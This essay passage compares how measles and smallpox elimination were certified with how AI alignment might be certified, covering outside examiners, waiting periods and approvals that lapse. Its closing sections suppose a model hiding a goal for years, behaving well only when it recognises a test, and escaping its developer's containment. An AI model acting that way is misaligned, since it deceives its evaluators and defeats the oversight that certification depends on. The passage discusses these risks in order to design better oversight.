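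Canada eliminated measles in 1998, but an outbreak that began in October 2024 lasted more than a year. On 10 November 2025 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's branch for the Americas, announced that Canada had lost its measles elimination status. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that Canada declared the outbreak over in October 2026 but must go 12 months without transmission to regain that status.

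On 17 November 2026, the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day. The United States had confirmed 5,412 cases so far in 2026, but short outbreaks started by travellers would not have counted against it, however many there were. PAHO had to establish whether later outbreaks belonged to the chain that began in Texas in January 2025, as Disease Daily's *Canada and the Region of the Americas Lose Measles Elimination Status* (2025) explains. PAHO concluded that the same strain had been spreading for at least 12 months.

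The US government's disease agency had reportedly reached the same conclusion. *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters article, attributes this to an unnamed source and says the agency's report is confidential. An admission against the agency's own interest is good evidence, but outsiders can't check the details.

The American outbreak passed the 12-month mark on 20 January 2026, so the United States kept its elimination status for about ten months too long. Particle News' *PAHO pushes US measles elimination review to November* (2026) reports that American officials had asked PAHO to move a special review from April to its regular November meeting. PAHO said scientists were still comparing the viruses' genomes, which may have been a good reason for the delay. But anyone who relied on the official status that summer would have been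 misled.

Losing measles elimination status has no formal consequences, according to a WHO statement in CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status*. This may make countries more willing to report honestly. The United States has left WHO, but it stayed in PAHO and submitted the evidence that led to the loss of its status. A developer that would lose billions of dollars if it lost its licence would have much more reason to hide the evidence, as local officials in Indonesia once hid smallpox.

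### How much alignment researchers could copy

People could trust these verdicts because officials had defined success beforehand, waited long enough for hidden cases to appear and let outsiders examine the evidence. The disease was also easy to recognise, and a country could lose its measles elimination status if measles returned.

The outside examiners would be the easiest part to copy. A government could give seats on a commission to experts from countries that a misaligned system would endanger, and to researchers who doubted the developer's claims. It could let them question any employee, which OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does not provide for. It could also pay rewards to staff who reported dangerous behaviour that their managers had ignored. But WHO could use a laboratory test to find out whether a suspected case was smallpox, and no comparable test would show whether a suspicious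 model was misaligned.

Agreeing on a definition beforehand would be harder for alignment, because nobody has a definition of it that is as easy to check as whether people are ill. Like WHO, a certifier could choose a narrower claim, for example that no frontier model had escaped its developer's containment for two years. This would be worth knowing, but after the break-ins of 2026 it would plainly be false. Even if it became true, many people would mistake this claim about containment for a claim about alignment.

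A waiting period would provide much less evidence about AI than it did about smallpox. The virus had to infect someone new every few weeks or die out, so each month without a case made it less likely that any chain had survived. A model with a hidden goal could behave well for two years and still have the goal. The smallpox virus was also the same in 1979 as in 1977, whereas developers replace their models within months.

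Governments could make approval of an AI system as easy to lose as measles elimination status. The American case suggests that approval should lapse automatically on a fixed date unless the developer has provided new evidence, so that postponing a meeting can't extend the approval. But a country that loses its measles status can still vaccinate people, whereas people might no longer be able to switch off a superintelligence.

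The visible sign of failure is the part of smallpox eradication that would be hardest to reproduce for AI alignment. A villager with no medical training could recognise smallpox from a picture on a card. Fenner and colleagues note that WHO's definition would have been impossible to use for tuberculosis, which can lie dormant for years in someone who seems healthy. A misaligned model with evaluation awareness could be even harder to detect than dormant tuberculosis, because it could behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

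Researchers who study what happens inside AI models are looking for something like the rinderpest blood test, which could reveal infection in cattle that looked healthy. Vets could try their test on animals they knew had caught the disease, but AI researchers mostly have only auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model for another team to find.
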